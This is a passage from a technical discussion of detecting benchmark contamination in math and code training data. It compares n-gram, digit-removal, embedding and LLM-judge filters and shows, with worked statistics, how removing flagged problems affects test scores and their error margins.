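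**A more general problem.** A training problem can contain a test problem as a special case. Take the MATH problem that asks for the remainder when 1 + 2 + ⋯ + 10 is divided by 9. A more general version would be: for an even number n greater than 2, find the remainder when 1 + 2 + ⋯ + n is divided by n − 1. The sum is n(n + 1)/2, and

n(n + 1)/2 − 1 = (n − 1)(n + 2)/2

Since n is even, (n + 2)/2 is a whole number, so the right-hand side is a multiple of n − 1 and the remainder is always 1. Setting n = 10 gives the test problem and its answer. An encoder may still place these two problems fairly close together, but a more abstract version, such as one about polynomials, could share almost no wording with the original.

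NVIDIA's judge has a label for training problems whose solution yields the test answer, either as a special case or as an intermediate step. For some questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, the judge found the answer as an intermediate step in the solution to a training problem. A filter that compares only the questions, as NVIDIA's did, can find these cases only if the questions are similar enough.

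**A problem inside a long document.** Suppose a web page contains 30 problems, each pair of which has a similarity of 0.5, and the encoder's vector for the page points in the direction of their average. If one of the 30 is an exact copy of a test problem, the similarity between the page and the test problem is

(1 + 29 × 0.5) / √(30 × (1 + 29 × 0.5)) ≈ 0.72

If the page has no copy, and the test problem has a similarity of 0.5 to all 30 problems, the result is

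(30 × 0.5) / √(30 × (1 + 29 × 0.5)) ≈ 0.70

The copy raises the similarity by only 0.02, so no practical threshold would detect it. Real encoders don't average whole problems like this, but the effect is similar. Splitting the text into chunks largely fixes this. NVIDIA's pipeline splits text into chunks, and it found the test questions its developers had hidden among other questions.

### The case for word matching

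The Allen Institute for AI tried exact matching, n-gram matching and embeddings to find benchmark questions in the public training data for Tülu 3, its 2024 family of open models. It reported that embeddings could in principle catch paraphrases, but that in practice it was hard to tell a paraphrase from a question of the same general kind. It therefore chose n-gram matching, which also found math problems that differed from test problems only in their numbers.

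The pairs at 0.898 support the first part of this argument, since a similarity score alone does not show how two problems are related. The usual reply is that word matching misses paraphrases and translations altogether. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), which covers a large collection of machine-translated training text, cites earlier evidence that translated benchmark questions can get past a text search and still inflate scores. NVIDIA's data contains Chinese versions of MATH-500 problems, so such translations do occur in math training sets.

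A developer can also use both methods. *Optimsyn* (2026), a paper on generating synthetic training data, describes a filter built with the Tülu team's toolkit. It searches for exact passages, then shared runs of five tokens, then similar embeddings. The researchers applied it to the validation examples that guide their data generation and left the tests unchanged. Their encoder, NV-Embed-v2, was among the 13 that Deng and colleagues tested. It chose the right answer for 52.1% of the questions with ordinary whole numbers, so the embedding step is unlikely to distinguish questions that differ only in such a number.

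### Matching with the digits removed

For problems with changed numbers, deleting all digits and then looking for exact matches is much simpler than using an encoder and can work better. Two questions that ask for the remainder of the same sum, one after division by 9 and the other by 8, become identical. In *Light-R1*, Wen, Cai and colleagues (2025) filtered the training data for a family of reasoning models this way. They also searched for shared 32-grams, and they checked their data against AIME 2024 and 2025, MATH-500 and a set of science questions. Deleting digits is unnecessary if number-changed variants don't count as contamination.

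The same check on public training sets matched 325 prompts in Open-Reasoner-Zero to MATH-500 problems, 196 in DeepScaleR, 100 in OpenThoughts-114k and none in LIMO. None of the public sets checked had a match with AIME 2024 or 2025. These totals include exact copies, so they don't show how many prompts had different numbers. Several prompts can also match the same test problem.

The text left after removing the digits has to match exactly, so small changes defeat the method. It would not match z⁴ + z² + 1 with z⁴ − z² + 1, because the signs differ. The *LARK* audit found a test problem about completing the square for x² + 2.6x + 3.6 and a training problem about completing the square for x² − 20x + 36. The method would not match these either, because the minus sign and the decimal points would remain.

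Added text can also hide a near-copy from exact matching. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026), which describes a search tool that allows inexact matches, lists a MATH problem about how often the digit 8 appears in the whole numbers from 1 to 1000. A text in the training corpus has the same question about the digit 9 and the numbers from 1 to 500, followed by a remark in brackets about how to count 99. The answers are 300 and 100. Deleting the digits would make the questions identical except for the remark, which is enough to make an exact comparison fail. The question is also too short to contain a 32-gram, so a search for shared 32-grams would miss the match too.

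Deleting digits can also merge problems that need different methods. The equations x^2 − 5x + 6 = 0 and x^3 − 7x + 6 = 0 both become x^ − x + =, although one is quadratic and the other cubic. Short problems are the most likely to be merged because they have few words to distinguish them. The false match in *MathShikkha* between a least-common-multiple problem and a greatest-common-divisor problem arose similarly, because the two shared only standard phrasing once their numbers and variables were masked.

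A minimum length reduces this risk. *daVinci-Prover* kept the digits in but had the same problem with short, generic statements. It automatically confirmed a match between ordinary-language problems only if the whole statement matched and contained at least 12 meaningful tokens. A filter that deletes digits could apply a similar rule and leave shorter matches for a person to check.

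## How does the filter compare with word matching and language-model judges?

In published tests, embeddings found many reworded questions that word matching missed, and LLM judges found even more, with few false positives. But a judge is too slow to compare every training item with every test problem, so developers usually use a faster method to select likely matches and have the judge check only those.

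### Reworded and translated algebra questions

In 2023, Yang, Chiang and colleagues compared the methods on three subjects from MMLU. For each subject they used 100 pairs made up of a question and an altered version of it, and 100 random pairs. An F1 score of 1 means that a method found all the real pairs and flagged no random ones, and guessing scores 0.5. The word-matching method looked for shared 10-grams, and the two encoders used a similarity threshold of 0.5.

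These are the results for abstract algebra, the subject closest to a math benchmark:

| Method | F1, reworded | F1, Chinese | Reworded pairs found | Chinese pairs found | Random pairs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-gram matching | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| English encoder | 0.985 | 0.179 | 99 | 10 | 2 |
| Multilingual encoder | 0.934 | 0.939 | 99 | 100 | 13 |
| LLM judge | 0.960 | 0.990 | about 92 | 98 | 0 |

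The last three columns, each out of 100, follow from the F1 scores. If a method finds T of the 100 real pairs and wrongly flags W of the random ones, then

F1 = 2T / (T + W + 100)

Yang, Chiang and colleagues also tested the methods on 100 exact copies. Assuming that every method found all of them, the number of correct matches (T) is 100, and the number of random pairs wrongly flagged (W) can be calculated from the F1 score. The multilingual encoder scored 0.939 on this test, so its W is 13. If every test used the same random pairs, each method's W stays the same, and T can be calculated from its other F1 scores.

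The multilingual encoder found nearly every true match, but it also flagged 13% of unrelated pairs, a weakness that is visible in the counts but not in the F1 scores. At that rate, the filter would flag practically every test question if the training set contained only 100 unrelated algebra questions. The threshold of 0.5 was too low for this encoder and subject. Word matching was worse, since it wrongly flagged 16 random pairs and found none of the altered questions.

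On reworded algebra questions, the English encoder scored slightly higher than the judge, but the judge was more consistent. Its F1 never fell below 0.94 across all three subjects and every kind of alteration. On US history questions, the English encoder scored 0 on Chinese versions, while the multilingual encoder found almost all of the Chinese versions but scored 0.111 on reworded English ones. The judge also did better on programming tasks, scoring 0.974 on Python solutions translated into C, while the better of two encoders scored 0.774.

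Random pairs are easy to reject, so the test is weak evidence of how a judge handles two different problems that look alike. The test also supplied the pairs, whereas in a real training set a search first has to find the altered question among many thousands of others.

### The Nemotron 3.5 pipeline

NVIDIA tested a complete pipeline, which *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* describes, and used it to filter the models' post-training data. It works as follows:

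1. For each training item, the program keeps only the user's request and strips recurring boilerplate.
2. It compares the request with every benchmark question in two ways. Word overlap is the share of the question's 8-grams and 13-grams that also appear in the request. Semantic overlap is the highest cosine similarity between their chunks.
3. For each benchmark question, it selects the 20 training items with the highest combined score, plus the top two on each measure alone. A pair goes to the judge only if its semantic overlap is at least 0.75 or its word overlap is at least 0.5.
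4. The judge, Claude Opus 4.6, reads both texts and returns a one-sentence reason, a label, a severity from 0 to 4, and its confidence in that severity.
5. The program removes the training item if the label is a contaminating one and the severity is at least 3.

Four of the judge's six labels count as contamination: direct copy, paraphrase, answer leakage (solving the training problem yields the test answer) and method leakage (the same method solves both problems, which differ only in details or numbers). The other two are for pairs that share only a topic or style, and for unrelated pairs. The judge rates severity separately, so it can label a problem with changed numbers as method leakage and still leave it in the training data if the advantage seems small. A similarity score is a single number, so it can't record the type of overlap and its severity separately.

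The pipeline removed 20,671 training items, about 0.09% of the data. The judge rated only about 3% of the pairs it examined as severe contamination. Removing every proposed item without a judge would therefore have deleted far more data, most of it harmless by the judge's standard.

To measure how much contamination the pipeline catches, NVIDIA altered questions from two benchmarks, neither in math. GPQA Diamond has graduate-level, multiple-choice science questions, and Terminal-Bench 2.1 has command-line tasks. NVIDIA used 13 kinds of alteration, most at four strengths. A different model from the judge wrote the paraphrases and translations, so the judge could not recognize its own writing. For clean examples, NVIDIA used 12,763 unaltered questions from other benchmarks in the same fields.

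At cut-offs that flagged none of the clean questions, word overlap alone found about a quarter of the altered questions. Embeddings alone, with a threshold of 0.85, found 61.2% for Terminal-Bench and 47.4% for GPQA. The language-model judge found 87.5% and 79.1%, with one false positive.

The next table gives the percentage of altered questions that at least one of the three methods found, for eight of the 13 kinds of alteration.

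| Alteration | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Hidden among other questions | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Nearby words reordered | 99.7 | 99.4 |
| Paraphrase | 97.2 | 93.2 |
| Translation | 94.7 | 79.4 |
| Only the beginning kept | 90.2 | 68.8 |
| More general version | 73.6 | 65.0 |
| Words deleted | 67.1 | 55.3 |

Recall was lower for GPQA. NVIDIA attributes this to GPQA's short questions, which contain less distinctive text than the long task descriptions in Terminal-Bench. Many math problems are also short, so the GPQA results are probably the better guide to a math benchmark.

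Some of the misses are not really failures, because NVIDIA counted even the most strongly altered questions as contaminated, although these had lost so much detail that they no longer identified the original. The single false positive is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because the clean questions came from other benchmarks and did not closely resemble the test questions. A judge that correctly separates two chemistry questions might still confuse two geometry problems that differ in one word.

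### Duplicates in real training data

Tests with altered questions cover only the changes the researchers thought of making. Spiesberger and colleagues instead searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, for existing duplicates of programming problems from MBPP and CodeForces. They did not search for duplicates of math problems. For each programming problem, they sampled pairs from the 0.1% of training items with the highest cosine similarity, and an LLM judge labelled each pair.

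Fewer than 1% of the pairs with a similarity below about 0.35 were duplicates. The share of duplicates rose steeply between 0.4 and 0.7, and above 0.8 it was 60% to 85%. A filter with a threshold of 0.8 would therefore be wrong on 15% to 40% of the pairs it flagged, and it would miss duplicates at lower similarities. Spiesberger and colleagues suggest 0.5 to 0.6 as a practical threshold for their encoder. That range would be far too low for the encoder that Singh and colleagues used on math problems.

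The researchers also ran standard decontamination methods on the pairs the judge had confirmed. The table gives the percentage of pairs each method removed.

| Method | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's rule: a shared run of 50 characters | 6.52 | 0.27 |
| The Olmo 3 pipeline | 5.83 | 0.10 |
| The Claude Opus 4.5 pipeline | 0.78 | 0.04 |
| UniXcoder, a code encoder, at 0.8 | not tested | 0.20 |
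| All methods combined, including three others | 10.87 | 0.57 |

The Olmo 3 pipeline did poorly even though its developers read many matches to tune its score and compared questions, answers and passages separately (*Olmo 3*, 2025). Embeddings don't solve the problem by themselves either. At a threshold of 0.8, the UniXcoder encoder removed about as few pairs as the word-matching methods, and Spiesberger and colleagues did not report its results at a lower threshold.

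This comparison favours embeddings because an embedding search found the pairs. It can show which duplicates word matching misses, but not which ones the embedding search missed, since those were never in the sample. It also counted training problems that are more general than the test problem as duplicates, and few word-matching filters are designed to catch these.

The language-model judge also made mistakes. Spiesberger and colleagues labelled 190 pairs by hand and ran the judge ten times on each. It recognized at least 96% of the pairs that posed the same task, but when the training problem was more general than the test problem, it missed 30.4% of the duplicates for CodeForces and 16.5% for MBPP. It wrongly labelled at most 5.5% of the pairs in any category of non-duplicates as duplicates.

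An error rate of 5.5% is serious when real duplicates are rare. If only 10 of 1,000 pairs were duplicates, a judge with that error rate would accept more false duplicates than real ones. To reduce these errors, the researchers had a stronger model recheck every pair the first judge accepted.

### Two-stage filters for math data

Yang, Chiang and colleagues proposed the basic two-stage design in 2023. For each test problem, an embedding search retrieves the most similar training items, and an LLM judge decides whether any of them is a reworded version. In MathInstruct, a collection of 262,000 training examples, their tool found reworded versions of 769 of the 5,000 MATH test problems. In MATH's own training set, it found reworded versions of 79, including a question about three-digit multiples of 11 that is too short to contain a 13-gram. These searches measured overlap but did not remove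 anything.

*DeepMath-103K* (He, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar filter for a training set of difficult math problems. The developers started with 2.87 million questions, many from an online math forum. For each, a multilingual encoder retrieved the five most similar questions from a pool of math and science benchmarks. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model, then judged whether any of the five was the same question or a paraphrase, and if so the developers discarded the training question. They took this method from Toshniwal and colleagues (2024), who developed it for OpenMathInstruct-2, another math training set. The method has no similarity threshold, because the judge receives the five nearest questions however distant they are.

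The judge applied a loose standard for what counts as the same question. In one published match, the training question is about the number of routes through a 20 × 20 grid, while the AIME problem is about the number of paths on an 8 × 8 grid that change direction exactly four times. Both involve grid paths, but memorizing the first answer would not help a model solve the second problem. Such errors do little harm to a developer with 2.87 million training questions, but using the same judge to filter the test set would have removed a good AIME problem.

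A person can also carry out the second stage. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Amazon filtered about 9 million fine-tuning examples. For AIME, another math competition and GPQA Diamond, the team first searched for shared 8-grams and found 26 contaminated pairs, all but one involving AIME 2024. They then ran an embedding search and read every training example with a high similarity to a test problem, which added 42 pairs.

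Most of the 68 pairs were exact or lightly reformatted copies of AIME 2024 problems. Many of the 42 additional pairs may therefore be reformatted copies rather than paraphrases, since formatting changes can break up the runs of words that an n-gram search relies on. The team removed the 58 training examples in the confirmed pairs and every borderline case, for a total of 658 examples. That is less than 0.01% of the data, so there was little reason to spend more time on the borderline cases.

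Reading matches also helped the team correct the word-matching stage. For one programming benchmark, that stage had flagged 11,874 training examples because they shared standard testing code with a single task. The team judged the matches harmless and kept the examples.

The invented example from the discussion of thresholds shows how much a judge can help. At a threshold of 0.80, the filter flagged 400 of 500 test problems, 57 of which had a real overlap. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of the real overlaps and wrongly accepts either 1% or 5.5% of the rest:

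| Filter | Real overlaps flagged | Wrongly flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 0.80 alone | 57 | 343 | 14% | 100% |
| Threshold of 0.90 alone | 39 | 21 | 65% | 68% |
| 0.80, then a judge with 1% false positives | 51 | 3 | 94% | 90% |
| 0.80, then a judge with 5.5% false positives | 51 | 19 | 73% | 90% |

Both judges do better than a threshold of 0.90 on each measure. But the less accurate judge still removes 19 good problems from the test set, so an evaluator should measure a judge's error rate before relying on it.

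### Pairs that the judge never sees

The main objection to a two-stage filter is that the judge can't correct an omission in the first stage. If the first stage proposes a share p of the real overlaps and the judge accepts a share j of those, then

recall = p × j

If the embedding search passes 90% of the overlaps to the judge and the judge catches 90% of those, the filter finds only 81% of the overlaps. A better judge can't raise the total above the share that the search passes on. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* lists this as a limitation of its pipeline, which keeps any contaminated training item that falls below the similarity threshold or outside a question's top candidates.

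Disguised problems, like the olympiad rewrites that Rashid and Kellis tested, are the most likely to drop out at this point.

Limiting candidates can also leave copies behind, as in filters that remove a fixed number of neighbours. NVIDIA's pipeline selects at most 24 training items per benchmark question, although the real limit may be higher because NVIDIA processed the data in separate pieces. A developer can reduce the risk of missing copies by rerunning the filter on the remaining data until the judge finds no more.

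Searching from the training side, as He and colleagues did, avoids that problem but has a smaller weakness. When the pool contains many benchmarks, five questions that only look similar can rank above the real match.

Using two different search methods also helps. NVIDIA's gate accepts a pair if either word overlap or semantic overlap is high enough, so a copy can reach the judge even if its embedding is misleading. Combining two encoders would work the same way.

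To estimate what the first stage misses, a developer can have the judge label a random sample of pairs from just below the gate. If the sample contains real overlaps, the gate is too high. The developer can also check the whole pipeline, including text preparation, by planting altered test problems in the training data. *Olmo 3* reports that the first version of its filter failed to decontaminate against SQuAD v2, a reading-comprehension test, because of a preprocessing error that no judge or threshold could have corrected.

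### Cost

Word matching takes the least compute of the three methods, since it needs no neural network. A 70-billion-parameter judge needs about 42 trillion operations to read two 100-token problems and 100 tokens of instructions, roughly 2,000 times as many as a 110-million-parameter encoder needs to embed one problem. The judge must also repeat this for every pair, while the encoder processes each text only once.

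The number of pairs therefore determines how much work the judge has to do. He et al. had up to 14.3 million comparisons to make, five for each of their 2.87 million questions. Starting from the test problems and searching the training set for their neighbours requires far fewer. With 20 neighbours for each of 500 test problems, the judge reads 10,000 pairs, whatever the size of the training set. A person who spent half a minute on each pair would need about 83 hours.

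NVIDIA's figures imply about 23 million training items and 30,000 benchmark questions, which makes roughly 690 billion possible pairs. If each removed item matched one question, the first stage left the judge about 690,000 pairs to check, or one in a million.

Spiesberger and colleagues suggest replacing similarity thresholds with a small open model that decides whether two items are duplicates. They fine-tuned two classifiers, one for each programming benchmark, on about 13,000 pairs that their judge had labelled. On new pairs, 97% to 98% of the items the classifiers flagged were duplicates according to the judge, and the classifiers found 89% of the duplicates for MBPP and 84% for CodeForces. These figures measure agreement with the judge, so the classifiers may have learned its mistakes. A math version would need its own labelled pairs, including plenty of variants with changed numbers.

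### Reproducibility

Word matching is also the easiest method to reproduce, because anyone with the same data, text preparation and run length will get the same matches. For example, *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026), a study of further training on one of NVIDIA's models, reports how many questions in each benchmark share a 13-gram with the training text. To check the search, the researchers planted 28 training passages in benchmark questions, and the search found all 28.

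An embedding filter also depends on its encoder. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (2026) traces how language models depend on other models. It lists the encoder in an NVIDIA decontamination filter as a dependency because the encoder determines which training data the developers keep. Another developer would need the same encoder to reproduce the filter.

A judge adds more variation. Spiesberger and colleagues ran theirs ten times on each pair, allowing some randomness in its answers. Agreement between the runs was 0.78 for CodeForces and 0.90 for MBPP, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. NVIDIA set the randomness to zero, which makes answers more stable, but its judge is a commercial model that other people can't run themselves and that may not remain available. Anyone can download and keep the open model used by He and colleagues.

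Publishing the pairs and the judge's verdicts solves much of this problem, since readers can then check the decisions without rerunning the model. It also helps to report several methods side by side, as Weerawardhena and colleagues did for exact matches, 8-gram overlap, embeddings and an LLM judge.

### When a threshold is enough

A similarity threshold alone is often good enough for filtering training data. If a developer has millions of problems and the filter flags 1% of them, adding a language-model judge would mainly save wrongly flagged problems that the developer can do without. When the training set is small, or the filter flags a large part of it, a judge can save useful problems.

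A threshold also works well when the only overlaps are copies and near-copies, and there is a clear gap in similarity between them and everything else. A judge would then make the same decisions, except perhaps about variants with changed numbers, which can also have a similarity close to 1.

There is seldom a good reason for a test-side filter to rely on a threshold alone, because checking the matches for a small test takes little work. AIME has 30 problems a year, so one person can read the ten nearest training items for each, 300 pairs in all, in an afternoon. For MATH-500, an LLM judge can compare every problem with its nearest neighbours, and a person can then check the problems it flags for deletion.

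## How does filtering change the test set and its scores?

Removing flagged problems from the test set makes the score noisier because fewer problems remain. It also changes the mix of problems, so the score is no longer directly comparable with published scores. Filtering the training data instead leaves the test set unchanged, but a developer who finds the overlap after training has to retrain the model.

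### How many problems filters flag

The number of flagged problems depends on the training data, the matching method and the definition of overlap. The table below compares counts from the filters described earlier with those from three other audits.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) audited two public training sets in *A Model Can Help Itself*. They pooled the results of five checks on words and characters, then reviewed the matches. They rejected matches that shared only stock text, such as answer instructions or generic definitions, but kept variants with changed numbers. Two papers on training reasoning models, *CROP* (2026) and *SRPO* (2026), describe smaller overlaps with MATH-500.

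| Source | Training data | Method | Test problems flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang, Chiang and colleagues | MATH training set | Embeddings, then LLM judge | 79 of 5,000 (1.6%) |
| Yang, Chiang and colleagues | MathInstruct | Embeddings, then LLM judge | 769 of 5,000 (15.4%) |
| *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* | NVIDIA's post-training data | Word overlap and embeddings, then LLM judge | A quarter of MATH-500 |
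| Li and colleagues | DeepScaleR | Word and character matching, then review | 67 of 500 (13.4%) |
| Li and colleagues | OpenThoughts-Math | Word and character matching, then review | 0 of 500 |
| *CROP* | Its distillation data | Exact and near-duplicate matches, checked by hand | 8 of 500 (1.6%) |
| *SRPO* | OpenThoughts-3 | Shared 8-grams | 3 of 500 (0.6%) |
| *Concise-9B* | Its training problems | Duplicate removal and shared 13-grams | 9 of 30 (AIME 2024), 11 of 30 (AIME 2025) |

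Only the first three rows involve embeddings, and in all three a judge made the final decision. A similarity threshold alone would probably have flagged more items.

Li and colleagues audited two training sets with the same method and got very different results. The result for OpenThoughts-Math was zero, probably because the OpenThoughts project removes test questions from its data and the audit reused two of that project's matching rules. Other public training sets do overlap with MATH-500. When He and colleagues compared six sets, they found pairs with a character similarity above 90% in most of them, though not in their own.

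A filter can remove many test problems that never leaked into the training data. The training problems for *Concise-9B* came from MATH, GSM8K, MMLU and GPQA, which all predate the 2024 AIME, so they can't include problems from the 2024, 2025 or 2026 exams. Yet the filter removed 27 of those 90 problems, probably because many AIME problems end with a stock sentence about relatively prime positive integers m and n, whose sum is the answer. That sentence is long enough to produce a 13-gram match with older competition problems in MATH. All 30 problems from the February 2025 Harvard-MIT tournament, which seldom uses that sentence, passed the same filter.

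The count does limit how far the score can fall. If a model scores p on n problems and the filter removes k of them, the score falls furthest when the model had solved all k:

largest possible fall = k(1 − p) / (n − k)

Removing the three problems in *SRPO* could lower the score by at most about 0.1 points. The paper reports a drop from 81.2% to 81.0%, which is consistent with that limit after rounding. The matches were common phrases such as "find the value of x such that", so there was no reason to remove the problems. For a model that scores 80% on MATH-500, removing 67 problems could lower the score by up to 3.1 points, and removing 125 could lower it by up to 6.7.

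### Wider margins of error

The standard error of a test score measures how much the score would typically vary from one sample of problems to another. For a model that answers each of n problems once and gets a share p right, the standard error is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

| Test | Score | Problems before | SE (points) | Problems after | SE (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, 67 problems removed | 80% | 500 | 1.8 | 433 | 1.9 |
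| MATH-500, a quarter removed | 80% | 500 | 1.8 | 375 | 2.1 |
| AIME 2024 | 60% | 30 | 8.9 | 21 | 10.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 60% | 30 | 8.9 | 19 | 11.2 |
| AIME 2024 to 2026 combined | 60% | 90 | 5.2 | 63 | 6.2 |

On the 21 remaining AIME 2024 problems, a score of 60% is compatible with a true ability of about 39% to 81%, using a 95% confidence interval of about two standard errors in each direction. The range for the complete exam is not much narrower, at about 42% to 78%.

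Removing a share q of the problems multiplies the score's standard error by 1/√(1 − q). Removing a quarter of the problems increases it by 15%, which is modest for MATH-500. One of the question-answering tests that Hartill and colleagues filtered lost 85% of its problems, which makes the standard error 2.6 times as large.

Evaluators often have a model answer each AIME problem many times and average the results. Li and colleagues used 32 answers per problem. Averaging reduces the random variation from individual answers, but not from the choice of problems on the exam. If a model always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest, extra answers don't reduce the standard error. Adding problems does, so it helps to combine exams. The competition problems used to test *Concise-9B* came from nine contests, and 279 remained after filtering.

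### A different test for every model

Each training set overlaps with different test problems, so a test-side filter leaves each model with its own version of the test. Suppose two models give identical answers to all 500 problems and score 79.5%. The first model's training data overlaps with 125 problems, on which both models score 90%, while the second model's data has no overlap. After filtering, the first model scores 76% on the remaining 375 problems, and the second still scores 79.5% on all 500. A leaderboard would show the second model 3.5 points ahead, although both models gave the same answers.

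An evaluator who filters MATH-500 and gets 76% also can't compare that score with another developer's published 79% on the full test, even if neither model is contaminated.

An embedding filter tends to remove routine problems, which have many close neighbours, and keep unusual ones. A single threshold also removes more problems from some subjects than from others.

### Flagged problems may be easier

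Many evaluators compare a model's scores on the full test and on the unflagged problems, and treat the difference as the effect of contamination. In an early example, the GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), flagged items that shared runs of words with the training data. It flagged more than half of the items in a quarter of its benchmarks, but most scores hardly changed without the flagged items.

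One exception was PIQA, a test about everyday physical tasks. The filter flagged 29% of its questions, and GPT-3 scored 3 points lower on the rest. But a model 25 times smaller, with much less capacity to memorize, showed a similar drop. The researchers suspected that the flagged questions were simply easier, though they could not prove it.

The routine math problems that an embedding filter tends to flag are also easier to solve, so the same bias is likely there. A model that has not trained on the flagged problems can help to measure it. In this invented example, the filter flags 125 of 500 problems:

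| Model | 125 flagged | 375 unflagged | All 500 | Gap between flagged and unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested model | 90% | 76% | 79.5% | 14 points |
| Uncontaminated model | 88% | 77% | 79.75% | 11 points |

Removing the flagged problems lowers the tested model's score by 3.5 points, from 79.5% to 76%. The tested model scores 14 points higher on the flagged problems than on the rest, but the uncontaminated model also scores 11 points higher on them, which contamination can't explain. Only the remaining 3 points suggest contamination. The flagged problems make up a quarter of the test, so this excess adds 0.75 points to the overall score. Subtracting it from 79.5% gives a corrected score of 78.75%.

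This calculation assumes that the tested model, without contamination, would also have had a gap of 11 points. That is plausible if the two models have similar abilities and training, but much less so if one of them solves nearly every problem, because a model that scores 99% on the unflagged problems can score at most one point higher on the flagged ones. The estimate is too low if the reference model has itself trained on some flagged problems, or if contamination has raised the tested model's score on the unflagged ones, as happened with MuSR.

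The estimate is also noisy. If the two models' results were independent, the 3-point excess would have a standard error of about 5 points. Models tend to fail on the same problems, which lowers the error, but with a correlation of 0.5 between their results it would still be about 3.6 points. With 125 flagged problems, an evaluator can't distinguish a 3-point excess from chance.

### Comparing models on the same problems

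To compare several models fairly, an evaluator can remove every problem that overlaps with any model's training data and score all the models on the rest. This doesn't require running the models again if the evaluator has kept their answers. *CROP* found eight overlapping problems in MATH-500 and used stored outputs to recompute every method's score on the other 492. Its own method kept its lead in the overall results.

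The common subset shrinks as more models are added to the comparison. If three training sets each overlap with a quarter of MATH-500, and the overlaps are independent, only 42% of the problems (about 211) pass all three filters, and the standard error at a score of 80% rises to 2.8 points. But the same popular problems tend to appear in many training sets, so the loss is usually smaller.

A paired comparison can make up for some of the lost precision. Instead of treating two scores as separate estimates, the evaluator looks at the problems on which the models differ. If only model A solves b of the n problems and only model B solves c, then A's lead and its standard error are

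lead = (b − c) / n

SE = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

Suppose filtering cuts a test from 500 problems to 375, of which model A solves 300 and model B solves 289. Both solve the same 272 problems, A alone solves another 28, and B alone solves another 17. A leads by 2.9 points, with a standard error of 1.8 points when the models' results are paired by problem. Without pairing, the standard error would be 3.0 points on the filtered test and 2.6 on the full test. In this example, pairing lowers the standard error by more than losing 125 problems raises it.

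The comparison in *Concise-9B* uses a related method, the paired bootstrap, which also works when each model answers a problem several times. A program draws problems at random from the test, allowing repeats, to make a new test of the same size. It calculates the difference between the models' scores on that test and repeats the process 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the differences form the confidence interval.

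On the 279 competition problems, the new model solved three more than the original, with an interval from 10 fewer to 16 more. Without pairing the two models' results on each problem, the interval would have been about 22 problems in each direction. Even with pairing, 279 problems were too few to show that the models' scores were within three percentage points of each other.

### Scores on flagged and unflagged problems

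Publishing the scores on flagged and unflagged problems alongside the full score lets readers judge the effect of the overlap. Li and colleagues did this for an experiment in which a model improved by training on its own answers. The model received questions from DeepScaleR without solutions, and nobody checked whether its answers were right. In one version, the model kept writing new training answers as it improved, while in the other, a frozen copy of the original model wrote them all. Both versions used the same questions, which overlapped with 67 MATH-500 problems, and each answered every test problem eight times.

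| MATH-500 problems | Improving model's answers | Frozen model's answers | Difference (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 500 | 65.0% | 40.7% | 24.4 | 21.7 to 27.1 |
| 67 flagged | 66.6% | 47.0% | 19.6 | 13.1 to 26.1 |
| 433 unflagged | 64.8% | 39.7% | 25.1 | 22.1 to 28.2 |

Both versions scored higher on the flagged problems than on the unflagged ones, the first by about 2 points and the second by about 7. The first version's lead was therefore slightly smaller on the flagged problems, although the interval for those problems is wide. If the overlap had caused the lead, the lead should have been larger on the flagged problems.

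The comparison can't show whether the overlap raised both scores, because both versions trained on the same questions. The contamination is also mild, since training on a leaked question with the model's own answer, which may be wrong, should help less than training on a correct solution.

### Worst-case deletion

Because an audit may flag the wrong problems, Li and colleagues calculated how small the difference between the two versions' scores could become if they removed any 67 problems, not just the flagged ones. The difference shrinks most when they remove the 67 problems where the first version's share of correct answers exceeds the second's by the most. With those problems removed, the first version still led by 16.2 points, so no choice of 67 problems could account for the whole 24.4-point lead.

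A reader who has only the overall scores can calculate a weaker limit. If the average difference over N problems is d, and the evaluator deletes M problems, the remaining difference is at least

(N × d − M) / (N − M)

In this case the limit is (500 × 0.24375 − 67) / 433, or 12.7 points. The difference would be at this limit if the first version answered all 67 deleted problems correctly every time and the second never answered any of them correctly.

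The method works best when the lead is large and the overlap is small. With 67 deletions from 500 problems, the limit is above zero only if the original lead exceeds 13.4 points. Most differences between competing models are much smaller. Suppose one model leads by 5 points because it alone solves 45 problems and its rival alone solves 20. Deleting those 45 problems, plus 22 that both models solve or both miss, would put the rival ahead by 4.6 points. With only eight deletions, as in *CROP*, no lead above 1.6 points can be reversed.

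Worst-case deletion also covers only the stated number of problems, so if the audit missed 50 overlaps, the evaluator would have to delete 117. Because the method uses stored answers, it can't correct for anything the models learned from leaked problems and applied to other problems.

### Choosing a threshold by its effect on the score

Scores on unflagged problems depend on the threshold, so evaluators can repeat the analysis at several. *DataComp-LM* (2024), a paper on selecting web text for training, uses two cut-offs for the share of a test item's tokens that also appear in the training data. One comparison left out items with more than 80% overlap, and the other kept only those with less than 20%. The researchers warned that the 20% cut-off might produce many false positives, while the 80% cut-off might miss real contamination.

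Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, turned this kind of repetition into a way of choosing the threshold, which they call ConTAM. They start from the idea that a filter should flag problems on which the model gained an unfair advantage. For each threshold, they calculate the estimated performance gain:

EPG = score on the full test − score on the unflagged problems

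They then divide the EPG by the standard error of a test with as many problems as the unflagged subset. If σ is the standard deviation of the results on the full test and N is the number of unflagged problems, then

z = EPG / (σ / √N)

The method picks the threshold with the highest z for each combination of model and benchmark. These invented results extend the earlier example of a model that scores 79.5% on 500 problems:

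| Threshold | Flagged | Unflagged | Score on unflagged | EPG (points) | σ/√N (points) | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 50 | 450 | 78.0% | 1.5 | 1.9 | 0.8 |
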